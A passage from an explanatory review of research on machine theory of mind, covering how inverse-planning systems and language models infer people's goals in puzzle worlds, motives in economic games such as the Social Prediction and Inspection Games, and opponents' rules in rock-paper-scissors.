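| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.10 |

Guessing would score 0.25, and a perfect 1.00 is impossible because some of the puzzles leave the goal ambiguous. The correlation of 0.93 is higher than the 0.85 between a typical rater's own answers and the average, so CLIPS predicted the group better than most of its members did. Its choice of which keys to fetch or doors to open matched the raters' even more closely, at 0.96.

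CLIPS's lead over the raters on the true gem means less, because the raters ticked boxes instead of giving probabilities. They also earned a bonus of one point for ticking only the right gem, half a point for ticking two gems including the right one, and so on. Raters could not expect to gain by ticking a second, less likely gem, so some may have left out gems they thought possible.

The moves added more information when combined with the request than they did alone. Alone, they raised the probability of the true gem only from 0.25 to 0.31, but adding them to the request raised it from 0.55 to 0.74. The invented example shows how this can happen. The moves don't distinguish yellow from blue, but they make red less likely, and red is the gem that the request doesn't rule out.

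The size of the gap between 0.31 and 0.74 depends on the puzzles, so it is not a general measure of how much speech helps. The player speaks after only a few moves, and the researchers wrote many of the requests so that a listener would need the moves to understand them. Inferences from the moves alone would be more accurate if the player walked further before speaking, and the moves would be unnecessary if the player named the gem.

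The pattern held in a second setting, a simulated household with 6 to 12 possible goals. In one problem, the player puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives". The number of plates indicates how many of each are needed. CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from the requests alone and 0.25 from the moves alone.

CLIPS got the goal badly wrong in one of the 30 gem puzzles, and the robot then helped with the wrong gem. More broadly, CLIPS has to go through every goal and every possible command, which is feasible with four gems but not with the plans open to a chess player. It also assumes that the player is trying to be helpful, so an opponent who asked for a red key as a bluff would fool it.

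### Language models on the same boards

GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images, dates from 2023, so its score of 0.29 is out of date. The test was also weak at the time. The human raters watched the moves as an animation, whereas GPT-4V received only the final frame. It had the same written rules as the raters, but no worked examples.

Much of GPT-4V's trouble came from misreading the picture. It named labels that weren't on the board and misjudged which gems were behind which doors. In the puzzle with three red keys, it reasoned that someone who asks for a red key probably wants the red gem, and told the robot to fetch Key 1. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues noted that its reasoning about keys and doors was otherwise coherent, and suggested that a model might do much better with a symbolic description of the board.

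Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, tried something close to that. They took 16 of the CLIPS boards, wrote 20 new requests, and gave the models each board as text with the player's moves described in words. The player was again simulated. A reply counted as correct if it served the player's actual goal. For comparison, 52 students did the same task.

With a plain prompt containing two solved problems, GPT-4o identified the goal in 50% of the scenarios and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in 60%. The students, who had the same information, scored 80.4%. A longer prompt with seven worked examples and some extra rules raised GPT-4o to 85% and DeepSeek-R1 to 80%. It also raised Gemma-3-27B, a smaller open model, from 5% to 30%.

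It would be too generous to call this human-level performance, since the students never got the extra help and GPT-4o led them by only about one scenario in twenty. With the plain prompt, the models often treated the request as separate from the player's goal. When the player asked for a red door to be opened and the gem was behind both a red door and a blue one, they opened the red door and stopped. The extra rules told them to work out which gem the player wanted and make sure the player got it. Since these rules improved performance, some of the earlier failures may have come from the models not realising that the task required an inference.

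Other mistakes came from misreading the board. One request was for "a red key", but the player needed two because two red doors blocked the way. Even with the longer prompt, DeepSeek-R1 fetched only the nearer key and wrongly claimed that walls cut off the other. The students also made mistakes. When one of two red keys lay behind a blue door and the player was walking towards a blue key, only 56% of them worked out the plan, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both got it right with the longer prompt.

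In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) used text to explain the rules of a puzzle game rather than to convey a player's request. They varied these rules between versions. In one version a door needs two keys, in another a single key opens every door of its colour, and in a third a key opens only doors of a different colour. The observer sees the player's moves as a series of pictures and rates how likely each gem is to be the player's goal.

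Ying and colleagues' system, LIRAS, uses a language model (Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) to translate the written rules into a formal description of the game, along with what the player might want or know. The model also reads the pictures square by square. A separate program then does the inverse planning. Ying and colleagues scored the results by their correlation with human ratings, so a high score means the judgments are humanlike, though they may still be wrong.

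LIRAS scored between 0.74 and 0.79 on all five versions of the game, about as well as one half of the raters predicted the other half. OpenAI's o3, working directly from the pictures and rules, did about as well on four versions, with scores from 0.73 to 0.81. GPT-4o never scored above 0.40. The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 was large and took little time, and newer models have since overtaken o3, so current models would probably do better still.

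The exception for o3 was the version with reusable keys, where it scored 0.52. In one example, the player walks up and turns right, towards a blue key. Under the ordinary rules, this suggests the player wants gem B, because a player who wanted gem A would have gone for a closer key. When keys are reusable, the blue key opens both doors on the way to gem A, and people rate the two gems about equally likely. o3 did the opposite, rating the gems about equal under the ordinary rules and favouring B when keys were reusable. It could follow the game in general, but in this case it failed to work out how the new rule changed the routes.

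Ying and colleagues also removed the inverse-planning program and had Gemini estimate the probabilities itself from the formal description it had written. The scores fell to between −0.11 and 0.57. Gemini could therefore describe the game well enough for a planner to use, but couldn't reliably estimate the probabilities itself. Its translations weren't always reliable either, so the researchers had to generate new ones until one ran.

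### Recognising a goal without a planner

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test in which language models had to do the whole inference. The models got no examples and no extra training, which is what "zero-shot" means. They received the formal rules of a small world, its starting state, a list of possible goals and some of the moves from a plan, and had to give each goal a probability. The problems came from a standard collection used in planning research, with tasks such as stacking blocks and delivering packages, so they involved no human play.

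The comparison program relies on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a given goal must include. If the only way to reach a gem is through the blue door, for example, unlocking that door is a landmark for that gem. The program calculates what share of each goal's landmarks has already appeared among the moves and picks the goal with the largest share. The table shows how often each system's top-rated goals included the true one.

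| Share of moves shown | Landmark program | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% |
| 30% | 59% | 69% | 37% | 32% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% |
| 70% | 87% | 86% | 55% | 38% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, led early partly because of the scoring. A system could name several goals as equally likely and count as correct if the true one was among them. With 10% of the moves, GPT-OSS-20B named 4.9 goals on average and the landmark program named 1.3. When Gusmão and colleagues divided the credit by the number of goals named, the landmark program led by 39% to 28%. With all the moves, GPT-OSS-20B led on this measure by 94% to 89%.

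GPT-4o hardly improved when it was shown more of the plan. Gusmão and colleagues interpret this as a failure to combine evidence. They think the model bases its guesses on what people usually do with blocks and packages, and doesn't update them as it gets more moves. Its explanations fit this interpretation. In one case, it justified a wrong answer by citing two blocks that appeared nowhere in the moves. A fourth model, Qwen 3.5-9B, often returned nothing.

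Surprisingly, though, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's best model at the time of the experiments. The most likely reason is that it wrote much more. GPT-OSS-20B produced roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, presumably most of them in working through the problem. GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200 and GPT-4o about 900, which is not much more than a model needs to score every goal and add an explanation. The required format also put the scores before the explanation, so a model that didn't work through the problem first had to score the goals before it had followed the blocks from move to move.

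Gusmão and colleagues asked for the scores before the explanation so that the explanation wouldn't influence them. They regard GPT-4o's flat results as a real weakness, and say that nobody has yet tried the reverse order. Until someone does, the table is better evidence of how well GPT-5.4 answers quickly than of what it can infer. Reasoning before answering made a similar difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which applied a player's rule correctly far more often in its reasoning mode than in its chat mode.

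The prompt also failed to mention that moves were missing, so the models often saw sequences that were impossible as written, such as putting down a block that nobody had picked up. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes ignored the gaps and sometimes gave up and rated all the goals equally. Qwen declared one sequence impossible and refused to continue. This flaw can't explain the errors on complete plans, however. In one problem with every move available, GPT-5.4 worked out a ten-block stack incorrectly and chose the wrong goal.

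### Giving the language model part of the job

One reader of Armstrong's blog post proposed using language models to predict behaviour and Bayes' rule to weigh the evidence. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes such a system, called LAIP. The language model lists hypotheses about what someone wants and, at each step, estimates how likely each available action would be under each hypothesis. After the person acts, Bayes' rule is used to update the probabilities of the hypotheses. The language model does the job that the planner does in CLIPS, so the method can be used where nobody has written a planner.

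In the main test, a simulated person looks for lunch. From the first room, only the Chinese restaurant is visible. The person walks through a second room to a third, sees that the Japanese restaurant is closed, turns back and eats at the Chinese one rather than at a Mexican restaurant. The sensible conclusion is that the person likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican.

GPT-4o had 20 hypotheses to choose from, so an even guess would give each one 5%. It gave the correct hypothesis 1.2% when asked directly, 11.9% when told to think step by step, and 48.4% as part of LAIP. When the person turned back even though the Japanese restaurant was open, LAIP's figure correctly fell to 0.3%. Two other prompting methods raised the probability that the person preferred Chinese food, apparently because the walk ended at the Chinese restaurant.

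Gelpí and colleagues then tested seven models on ten different walks and compared their answers with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. When ordinary arithmetic outside the models did the updating, all seven models' answers correlated with the ideal ones, and GPT-4o's correlation reached 0.94. When the models had to do the updating themselves, only three models' answers correlated with the ideal ones. GPT-4o was one of the three, and the outside arithmetic did not improve its answers. It did better when it had to consider each hypothesis separately, which it seems not to have done when asked for a conclusion straight away.

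LAIP still depends on good predictions. On 300 questions about people searching an apartment for something, it raised GPT-4's score from 34.0% to 67.5%, close to the 74.0% that humans scored. But it did poorly when the person searching was mistaken about where things were, scoring 46.6% compared with 76.7% for humans. To predict that person's actions, the model has to reason from their mistaken belief, and Bayes' rule can't correct the prediction if it doesn't.

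LAIP did better than GPT-4o alone at interpreting choices that circumstances force on people, which matters for recognising constraints. Alice, a simulated office worker, likes Thai and Indian food but eats something else in three scenes out of four because she is ill or nothing better is available. GPT-4o alone mostly concluded that she likes plain food. LAIP gave her two true preferences a combined probability of 37%, compared with 5% without the method. When someone is ill, a plain meal is likely under almost any hypothesis about their tastes, so it hardly changes the probabilities.

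This approach takes many calls to a language model, because every hypothesis needs its own prediction at every step. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to infer goals in one go. During training, the model watches someone act and proposes several goals with probabilities. A planner or another language model then calculates how likely the observed actions would be under each goal. The training rewards goals that make the actions likely, with a bonus for keeping alternatives open. The paper reports that small models trained this way are faster and more accurate than methods that carry out the inference explicitly. The training doesn't require anyone to know the true goals, but it can't teach the model to distinguish between goals that explain the same actions equally well, because they earn the same reward.

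Other researchers have language models set up more of the problem. In *AutoToM* (2025), the model also determines whether an explanation needs beliefs as well as goals, and which moments matter. Ying and colleagues tried AutoToM on their gem puzzles, but it didn't work because the models they used couldn't describe the pictures accurately enough. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) compares robots that have a list of 30 possible recipes with robots that have no list. Having no list is closer to ordinary games, where the observer isn't told the possible plans.

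Almost all the players in these experiments were scripted or simulated. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* is an exception. Its construction robot worked with five graduate students without seeing their target views. The language model did most of the inference, and a fixed program only checked that the robot's moves were physically possible. The pairs needed fewer steps, and the students trusted the robot more, when it tried to infer the target than when it did not. These results are encouraging, but five people is a very small sample, and finishing in fewer steps is only indirect evidence that the robot had inferred the right target.

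## Inferring people's motives in economic games

A goal such as getting the yellow gem ends once the player reaches it, but a motive such as greed carries over to the next game. Shrestha and colleagues tested whether language models can infer such motives and use them to predict a player's choices. They gave several recent open and closed models two games that psychologists had already used with people. In the Social Prediction Game, the model predicts one player's choices over a series of rounds. The Inspection Game then puts the same player in a new situation, where the earlier choices help the model only if it has worked out the motive behind them.

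### The Social Prediction Game

Each round is an economic game in which a player and an opponent separately decide whether to share their coins or keep them. They get 10 each if both share and 5 each if both keep. If only one shares, the two payoffs vary from round to round and determine the kind of game. The table gives an invented example of each kind and shows what a greedy player and a risk-averse player would do.

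| Game | Payoff for sharing alone | Payoff for keeping alone | Greedy player | Risk-averse player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony Game | 7 | 8 | Shares | Shares |
| Snowdrift Game | 7 | 13 | Keeps | Shares |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 8 | Shares | Keeps |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 13 | Keeps | Keeps |

The greedy player considers only the best possible result of each choice. Sharing can bring 10, so this player shares unless keeping could bring more. The risk-averse player considers only the worst result. Keeping always brings at least 5, so this player shares only if sharing while the other player keeps would bring more than 5.

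The players are programs, but van Baar and colleagues (2021), who introduced the game, took these two rules from human play. Each rule describes about a fifth of people. The other two players are the reversed ones that Vigil-Escalera and colleagues also used. As in their study, every player shares in exactly half of the rounds, here 8 out of 16.

Suppose a player shares in a Harmony Game and then keeps in a Snowdrift Game. The first choice rules out both reversed players, and the second rules out the risk-averse one. That leaves the greedy player, who will share in a Stag Hunt and keep in a Prisoner's Dilemma. An observer who knew all four rules in advance would have to guess twice, once in the first round and again in the first round where the two remaining candidates differ. Each guess would be wrong half the time, so the observer would make one mistake per player on average, for an accuracy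 of 94%.

People do worse than this because nobody tells them the rules. In one experiment, 150 adults predicted the greedy player's choices with 87.0% accuracy but the risk-averse player's with 56.3%. They averaged 46.5% for the reversed players.

To find out how people make these predictions, van Baar and colleagues fitted a learning model to their answers. Each motive has a weight and predicts either sharing (+1) or keeping (−1). The weighted average of these predictions, put through a noisy-choice formula, gives the probability that the player will share. After each round, the weights change:

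new weight = old weight + learning rate × (choice − P(share)) × prediction

Here the choice is 1 if the player shared and 0 if not. Suppose an observer puts the chance of sharing in a Snowdrift Game at 60%, and the player keeps. With a learning rate of 0.2, the weight for greed, which predicted keeping, rises by 0.12, and the weight for risk aversion, which predicted sharing, falls by 0.12. Both changes raise the observer's estimate of the chance that the player will share in a Stag Hunt. An observer who judged players only by how nice they are would lower that estimate.

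This model fitted most participants better than a model in which people learned about each type of game separately. According to the fits, 87% of participants considered greed as a possible motive and only 21% considered risk aversion, which helps explain why participants found the risk-averse player so hard to predict.

### Near-human accuracy without learning

The best models that Shrestha and colleagues tested came close to human accuracy when the players had human motives. These models didn't improve over the rounds, and the researchers conclude that this was because the models missed the statistical patterns in the players' choices.

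The design of the game makes it easy for a model to match people without learning anything. A model that always predicts greedy play would be right in all 16 rounds with the greedy player and in 8 of 16 with the risk-averse player, because the two players differ only in the Snowdrift Game and the Stag Hunt. Its average would be 75%, slightly higher than the 71.6% that the 150 adults averaged on the same two players. The same strategy would score only 25% with the reversed players.

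A language model could easily have picked up such an assumption. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) notes that there is ample data on how people play classic games of this sort, and the Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks. Flat accuracy is what we would expect if the models relied on prior expectations, but it doesn't prove that they did.

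The adults' scores are also a little like those of someone who assumes other players are greedy, so on their own they are not very strong evidence that people infer motives. A second experiment provides better evidence by tracking the eyes of 50 people as they played. Over the first four to eight rounds with a greedy player, they looked more and more at the payoff for keeping alone, which determines what a greedy player does. With a risk-averse player, their attention shifted towards the payoff for sharing alone.

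### The same player in a new game

In the Inspection Game, the player is an employee and the observer is the employer. The employee either shirks or works, which takes effort and earns the employer money. The employer pays a wage in both cases, but can pay for an inspection and withhold the wage if the employee is shirking.

Suppose the wage is $20 and the employee would pay $10 to avoid the effort of working. Working is then worth a certain $10, while shirking pays $20 without an inspection and nothing with one. The greedy player will shirk because $20 is the best possible result, and the risk-averse player will work because nothing is the worst. If an inspection costs $10, it pays off on average when the chance of shirking is above 50%. An employer can therefore decide whom to inspect by inferring each player's motive, but not just from noticing that both players share half the time.

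When 153 adults played the employer, they never found out whether the employee had worked, so they had to rely on what they had learned in the Social Prediction Game. On average, they were willing to pay $20.10 to inspect the greedy player and $15.11 to inspect the risk-averse one. Those who had predicted more accurately in the first game distinguished more sharply between the two players in the second. The language models in Shrestha and colleagues' study neither recognised the player's motive nor used information from the first game in the second.

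In Brown University's *Study reveals how humans learn hidden motives to achieve accurate social prediction*, Nassar, one of the researchers, says that combining experiences in completely new situations is more impressive than learning from experience.

However, the human standard isn't very high. Before the inspections began, the adults estimated on average a 41.3% chance that the greedy player, who never works, would work, and a 54.8% chance for the risk-averse player, who always does. People transferred the motive in the right direction, but their estimates for the two players were only 13.5 percentage points apart. A model that couldn't transfer the motive at all would give the same estimate for both.

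*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a statistical model of preferences and mistakes to players' choices in one game, then used it to predict their choices in another. The players were language models with assigned personas. The fitted model wasn't given the persona instructions, yet it generally predicted choices at least as accurately as a benchmark that was given the intended preferences and assumed perfect play. It was less reliable at predicting a game's overall results, and its performance depended heavily on which game supplied the data. The study doesn't show how well the method works on people, but it suggests that allowing for mistakes can matter as much as knowing what a player wants.

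### Could the prompt or the model explain the failure?

A model may be able to reason about motives but do so only when prompted. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), models that played the Inspection Game themselves earned more when they had to predict the opponent's action first. But predicting an action differs from looking for a motive. A prompt that told the model to compare the best and worst result of each choice would probably help more. It would also reveal much of the answer, because the model would only have to decide which of the two comparisons the player cares about.

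The information in the prompt matters too. A record such as "share, keep, share" is almost useless without each round's payoffs, since the motive shows only in how the choices change with them. The labels can also matter, because a model that reads "cooperate" and "defect" is more likely to fall back on what it has read about the Prisoner's Dilemma. For the adults, van Baar and colleagues replaced the names of the two choices with colour words and changed which colour stood for which choice with each new player. The length of the record is a less likely explanation, because 16 rounds with their payoffs fit into a few hundred words.

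The choice of model may well matter most. Gonzalez-Fernandez, Lu and Normann asked GPT-5 and paid human forecasters to predict what people would do in one of three economic games, based on the messages the players had sent each other beforehand. GPT-5 consistently did better than the human forecasters, especially when the players' interests were aligned and both could send messages. The result is more relevant than one about programs because the players were real people, but a promise to cooperate is a much more direct clue than a series of choices. GPT-5 also didn't have to say why anyone would keep the promise.

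Reasoning before answering could also help, as it did for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because eliminating candidate motives in the Social Prediction Game takes only a few steps. A current reasoning model could plausibly do this if given the four rules. Coming up with the motives without a list, as the adults had to, is harder.

To find out where a model goes wrong, researchers could add a control in which they tell it that the employee is greedy and then ask whether the employee will shirk. If the model answers correctly, its errors come from inferring the motive from the choices. If not, it can't apply the motive even when told what it is, so more evidence from the first game wouldn't help.

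### Working backwards from a prompt

Xie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Categorize Strategic Situations*, start from a choice that people made and search for a prompt that gets a language model to make the same choice. They then treat the wording of the prompt as a description of the motive. Mei says in the University of Michigan's *Can AI explain human behavior?* that this approach is appealing because people are often bad at explaining their decisions and sometimes make up stories that merely sound good, whereas researchers can change a model's prompt as often as they like and see what happens.

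The human choices come from MobLab, a platform for economics classes. The data cover 68,779 people in 58 countries, mostly college students, and include only each person's first round of each game. Two of the five games have two roles, so the researchers studied seven situations. One is the Dictator Game, in which a player receives an imaginary $100 and decides how much to give to someone else, who has no say.

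The procedure for a gift of $0 runs as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives the rules of the game and the target choice, and writes a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that a chatbot receives before the user's message. The prompt has to describe a kind of person without mentioning the game or the choice.
2. GPT-4o plays the game ten times with this prompt, each time in a new conversation. The first prompt described a decision-maker out to "maximize your own benefit", and GPT-4o mostly gave $1.
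3. GPT-4o learns that the prompt missed the target and revises it. The new version described "an uncompromising negotiator who prioritizes keeping all resources to yourself", and GPT-4o now gave $0.

The search allows up to three revisions, and Xie, Mei and colleagues ran it five times for every possible choice. They also kept the unsuccessful prompts, since each still produces some choice. One prompt for a gift of 70% describes someone "naturally generous" who likes to exceed what others expect.

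The Dictator Game produced 1,892 prompts. If every whole-dollar gift from $0 to $100 was a target, the maximum was 2,020, so most searches must have used all or nearly all of their revisions. This is understandable, because ordinary descriptions of character are too coarse to distinguish someone who gives $31 from someone who gives $34.

Finally, a program gives each prompt a weight, so that the mixture as a whole produces the same spread of gifts as the human players. The researchers measured the match by the average amount by which gifts would have to change to turn one spread into the other:

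| Source of the gifts | Distance from all human gifts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its default prompt | $25.58 |
| GPT-4o with the weighted prompts | $0.74 |
| A random sample of 1,000 human gifts | $0.69 |

The mixture therefore matched the human players nearly as closely as a sample of those players would. But the program could have matched almost any distribution of gifts, because it could choose from 1,892 prompts that together covered the full range. A close match shows that GPT-4o can produce every kind of gift that people make, but it reveals little about why people make them.

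The wording of the prompts does at least relate sensibly to GPT-4o's choices. Prompts with words such as "generous" and "goodwill" led to larger gifts, and prompts with "retain" and "self" led to smaller ones. Across the seven situations, the presence or absence of 50 common keywords explained between 39% and 67% of the variation in its choices. The same prompts also pushed Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in similar directions. So the prompts work through their meaning, rather than as arbitrary strings that happen to trigger the right number.

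### How this differs from inverse reinforcement learning

Xie, Mei and colleagues place their method alongside revealed preference, in which economists infer what people want from what they choose. Inverse reinforcement learning belongs to the same family. The methods differ mainly in what connects the motive to the choice.

Suppose someone gives $30 out of $100. To explain this with inverse reinforcement learning, a researcher has to write down what the person might value. One possibility is that people want money but dislike inequality:

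value = money kept − k × (difference between the two players' money)²

Each extra dollar given away narrows the difference by $2. When k is 1/160, giving more stops being worth the dollar once the difference has fallen to $40, at a gift of $30. If the same person had $200, they would also stop at a difference of $40, giving $80.

Another possibility is that the person cares about proportions:

value = 0.7 × log(money kept) + 0.3 × log(gift)

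This person gives 30% of any amount, so $30 out of $100 and $60 out of $200. The two formulas fit the first gift equally well, but a second game with $200 would show which is more accurate.

A prompt about moderate generosity fits both of these people. Its prediction for the $200 game depends on how GPT-4o interprets the words, so GPT-4o replaces the formula. The advantages are that nobody has to decide in advance which motives are possible, and a reader can understand the result without mathematics. But the result is hard to check, because nobody knows exactly how GPT-4o converts "generous" into a number, and a different model may do so differently.

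The search also stops once it finds a prompt under which the observed choice is likely, so it leaves out the prior and the comparison with rival motives that Bayes' rule requires. Xie, Mei and colleagues collected many prompts for each gift, but they chose the final weights to fit the spread of choices, and the weights don't measure how plausible each motive is. If two prompts both lead the model to give $50, the human data provide no basis for choosing between them.

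### Do the prompts carry over to other games?

Xie, Mei and colleagues also tested the mixture of prompts from each situation in the other six. By their figures, these prompts produced play closer to that of humans than the default prompt did in 36 of the 42 combinations. One example is the banker in the Trust Game, who has received money from an investor and decides how much to return. With the prompts from the Dictator Game, the distance from human play was 4.05, compared with 20.35 for the default prompt.

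However, the default prompt is easy to beat. GPT-4o makes nearly the same choice every time with it, so almost any mixture with more variety will look more human. Some of the results are also hard to explain if the prompts describe motives. In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers a share of $100 and a responder accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The best borrowed prompts for responders came from the Bomb Risk Game, in which a player opens boxes for a dollar each and loses everything if one contains a bomb. That game affects nobody but the player, so it involves neither fairness nor pride.

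The prompts from the Dictator Game did worse than the default prompt when used for proposers in the Ultimatum Game, with a distance of 17.94 against 11.95. A likely reason is that many of them describe people who keep everything for themselves. A selfish person can do that in the Dictator Game, but has to offer enough to avoid a rejection in the Ultimatum Game. If so, the prompts describe a habit of keeping money more than a wish to have it, and the two lead to different choices when the other player can reject the offer.

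These comparisons concern whole populations, whereas Shrestha and colleagues asked about individual players. To test the method on individuals, researchers could find a prompt that matches one person's choice in one game and see whether it predicts that person's choice in another. The MobLab data might allow this, since they contain 82,057 records from 68,779 people, so some people must have contributed more than one.

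### Does the prompt name the cause?

A language model can reproduce a person's choice from a prompt that gives the wrong reason for it. Suppose three students each give $50 in the Dictator Game. One believes in equal shares, another worries about what the teacher will think, and the third is generous because the money is imaginary. GPT-4o will give $50 if the prompt describes someone who values fairness, which matches all three students' choices but only the first student's motive.

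The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Xie, Mei and colleagues applied their method to earlier studies of the Dictator Game and found that prompts they labelled "Selfish Maximization Tactics" were prominent among students, while prompts about generosity and fairness were more common among non-students. But if students give less, the method is bound to select prompts that make GPT-4o give less. Those prompts naturally describe selfish people, so the explanation for the difference in gifts comes from the language model rather than the data.

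Other critics doubt that experiments on language models can reveal anything about people. In Discover Magazine's *How AI Systems Fail the Human Test*, Gao and colleagues compare such experiments to a psychologist interviewing a parrot to understand its owner. The comparison is a little unfair to Xie, Mei and colleagues, who fit their prompts to what people did. It applies better to their interpretation of the prompts, which comes entirely from the model.

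Xie, Mei and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no guarantee" that motives and choices are related in people as they are in the model. Their abstract in the journal PNAS is also slightly more cautious than their July 2025 draft, changing "induce" to "might induce" in describing what economic situations make people think about. They still give several reasons to expect some insight into human behaviour.

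One reason is that language models have learned from a huge amount of human writing, which is also the reason Armstrong gave for letting them supply assumptions about people. But in much of that writing people are explaining their own decisions, and Mei's case for the method starts from the observation that people do this badly. If people often give fairness as the reason for a gift they made out of embarrassment, a model trained on their explanations will tend to make the same mistake.

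The paper also points out that the keywords match motives researchers had already proposed for these games, such as fairness in the Dictator Game and caution in the Trust Game. But GPT-4o was almost certainly trained on text about these games, so it may be repeating economists' explanations. The match would be good evidence if the model had arrived at those motives independently.

Xie, Mei and colleagues also argue that the prompts group the games in a way that is useful for comparing them, even if the prompts don't capture people's true motives. The prompts for investing resemble those for opening boxes, probably because both decisions involve risk, and the prompts for the Dictator Game resemble those for the Ultimatum Game, where players also divide money. Part of this pattern may come from the rules that GPT-4o read before it wrote the prompts. It was supposed to leave out anything specific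 to the game, yet the most important keyword for proposers was "proposal", and for bankers it was "investor". The claim about comparing games is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the student who gave $50 was being fair.

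## Finding the rule behind a sequence of moves

The $50 gift is hard to explain partly because it is a single choice. Rock-paper-scissors can provide hundreds of choices by the same player, and there is little doubt about the motive, since both players want to win. The hidden part is the rule the player uses to choose the next move. Suppose Ann and Ben have played three rounds:

| Round | Ann | Ben |
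|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper | Rock |
| 2 | Scissors | Paper |
| 3 | Rock | Scissors |

Ben may be cycling, which means always playing the move that beats his own last move, or he may be copying Ann's last move. Both rules predict that he will play Rock in round 4, so Ann can play Paper and win. Both rules then predict Paper in round 5. The two predictions stay the same for as long as Ann keeps winning, because her winning move is always the one that beats Ben's move in that round. She can therefore keep winning without learning which rule he follows.

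To find out, she has to give up a win. If she plays Rock in round 4, the round is a tie, and Ben will play Paper next if he is cycling and Rock if he is copying. The tie would also test a third rule that fits his moves so far. Ben may repeat his last move after a win, play the move that beats it after a loss, and play the move that loses to it after a tie. Because he has lost every round, this rule has predicted the same moves as cycling, but after a tie it predicts Scissors.

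### What people find and what they miss

These three rules come from an experiment that Brockbank and Vul published in 2024, in which 218 people each played 300 rounds against one of seven programs. A win earned three points, a tie none, and a loss cost one point. The programs followed their rules 90% of the time, so a player who knew the rule could win about 90% of the rounds, compared with 33% for random play. Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, report how often people won:

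| What the program's next move depended on | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| One player's last move, as in cycling or copying (four programs) | 57.9% to 66.5% |
| Its own last move and whether it won, lost or tied (two programs) | 41.3% and 39.7% |
| The last result and how it had changed its move the time before (one program) | 34.1% |

People clearly exploited the simple rules. They gained a small advantage against the two rules that depended on the result, and did no better than chance against the most complex one. These are averages, so a win rate of about 60% could mean either that everyone partly exploited a rule or that half the players found it at once and the other half never did.

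After the game, the participants described their opponent's strategy. One wrote that playing rock, paper and scissors in order led to a win or a tie, which describes a way of winning but not the opponent's rule. Another noticed that the opponent was copying and beat it easily, but wondered whether the exceptions, which were random, could be predicted.

### Proposing a rule, checking it and acting on it

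A player who loses to a complex rule may never have thought of it. The player may also have thought of it but failed to confirm it, or have known it and still chosen the wrong move. To separate these possibilities, Cross and colleagues used Hypothetical Minds, an agent built around a language model, as a stand-in for a human player. In most of the tests, the model was GPT-4o. The agent works as follows:

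1. GPT-4o reads the record of the game and writes down a guess about the opponent's rule in ordinary language.
2. It predicts the opponent's next move under each of the five best guesses so far. A correct prediction scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, and the value of the guess moves 30% of the way towards that score.
3. When a guess has a value above 0.7, the agent stops producing new guesses and plays the move that beats the predicted one.

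This scoring suits opponents who change strategy, because it gives most weight to recent rounds. But it also makes the agent quick to abandon a correct guess. Even a guess with the maximum value of 1 falls to 0.4 after one wrong prediction, and these opponents broke their own rules in about one round in ten. An observer using Bayes' rule would still count all the earlier successes.

The agent won 74% to 77% of its rounds against three of the four simple rules. Like people, it gained only a little against the rules that depended on the result, and nothing against the most complex one. Unlike people, it lost to the program that copied its last move. GPT-4o often mistook this program for one that played the move that beats the agent's last move. When Llama 3 replaced GPT-4o, the agent could beat the copying program but had trouble with cycling.

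Cross and colleagues then told the agent its opponent's true rule, and the agent's win rate rose above 80% against six of the seven programs, including both that depended on the result. It did nearly as well when it received a list of all seven rules and had to work out which one applied. The agent could therefore check these rules and act on them, but it usually failed to think of the ones that depended on the result. Even when told the most complex rule, the agent failed to exploit it. That rule took 352 words to describe and covered nine cases.

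Hints helped the agent, but keeping more than five guesses or making GPT-4o's guesses more random did not. When the prompt told GPT-4o to pay attention to what the opponent did after a win, a loss and a tie, the agent had win rates of 67% and 72% against the two programs whose moves depended on the previous round's result. An example of a similar but different rule raised the win rates less, to 47% and 58%.

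It is plausible that people also fail because they don't think of the right rule, but nobody gave the human players the rule or the hints, and Cross and colleagues say the idea still needs testing on people. The agent's pattern of wins was closer to the human pattern than that of GPT-4o without the guessing and checking, but it was still about three times as far from the human pattern as one half of the participants was from the other. The agent also played only three games in each condition. Its difficulty in thinking of rules may have come partly from its instructions, which suggested looking for an opponent who keeps playing the same move, although none of the seven programs did that.

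### How human play differs from the play of newer models

Newer models do better without a separate system for guessing and checking. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (2026), Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues had four models play 20 games each against Brockbank and Vul's programs in late 2025. They compared the results with those of 411 people, some of whom had played against eight other programs that looked for patterns in the player's moves and tried to exploit them.

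Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people. They found the simpler patterns sooner, though people eventually reached similar win rates. The three models did especially well against the two rules that depended on the previous result. Neither people nor models beat the most complex fixed rule. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on. For comparison, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fan and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 did no better than random play over ten rounds.

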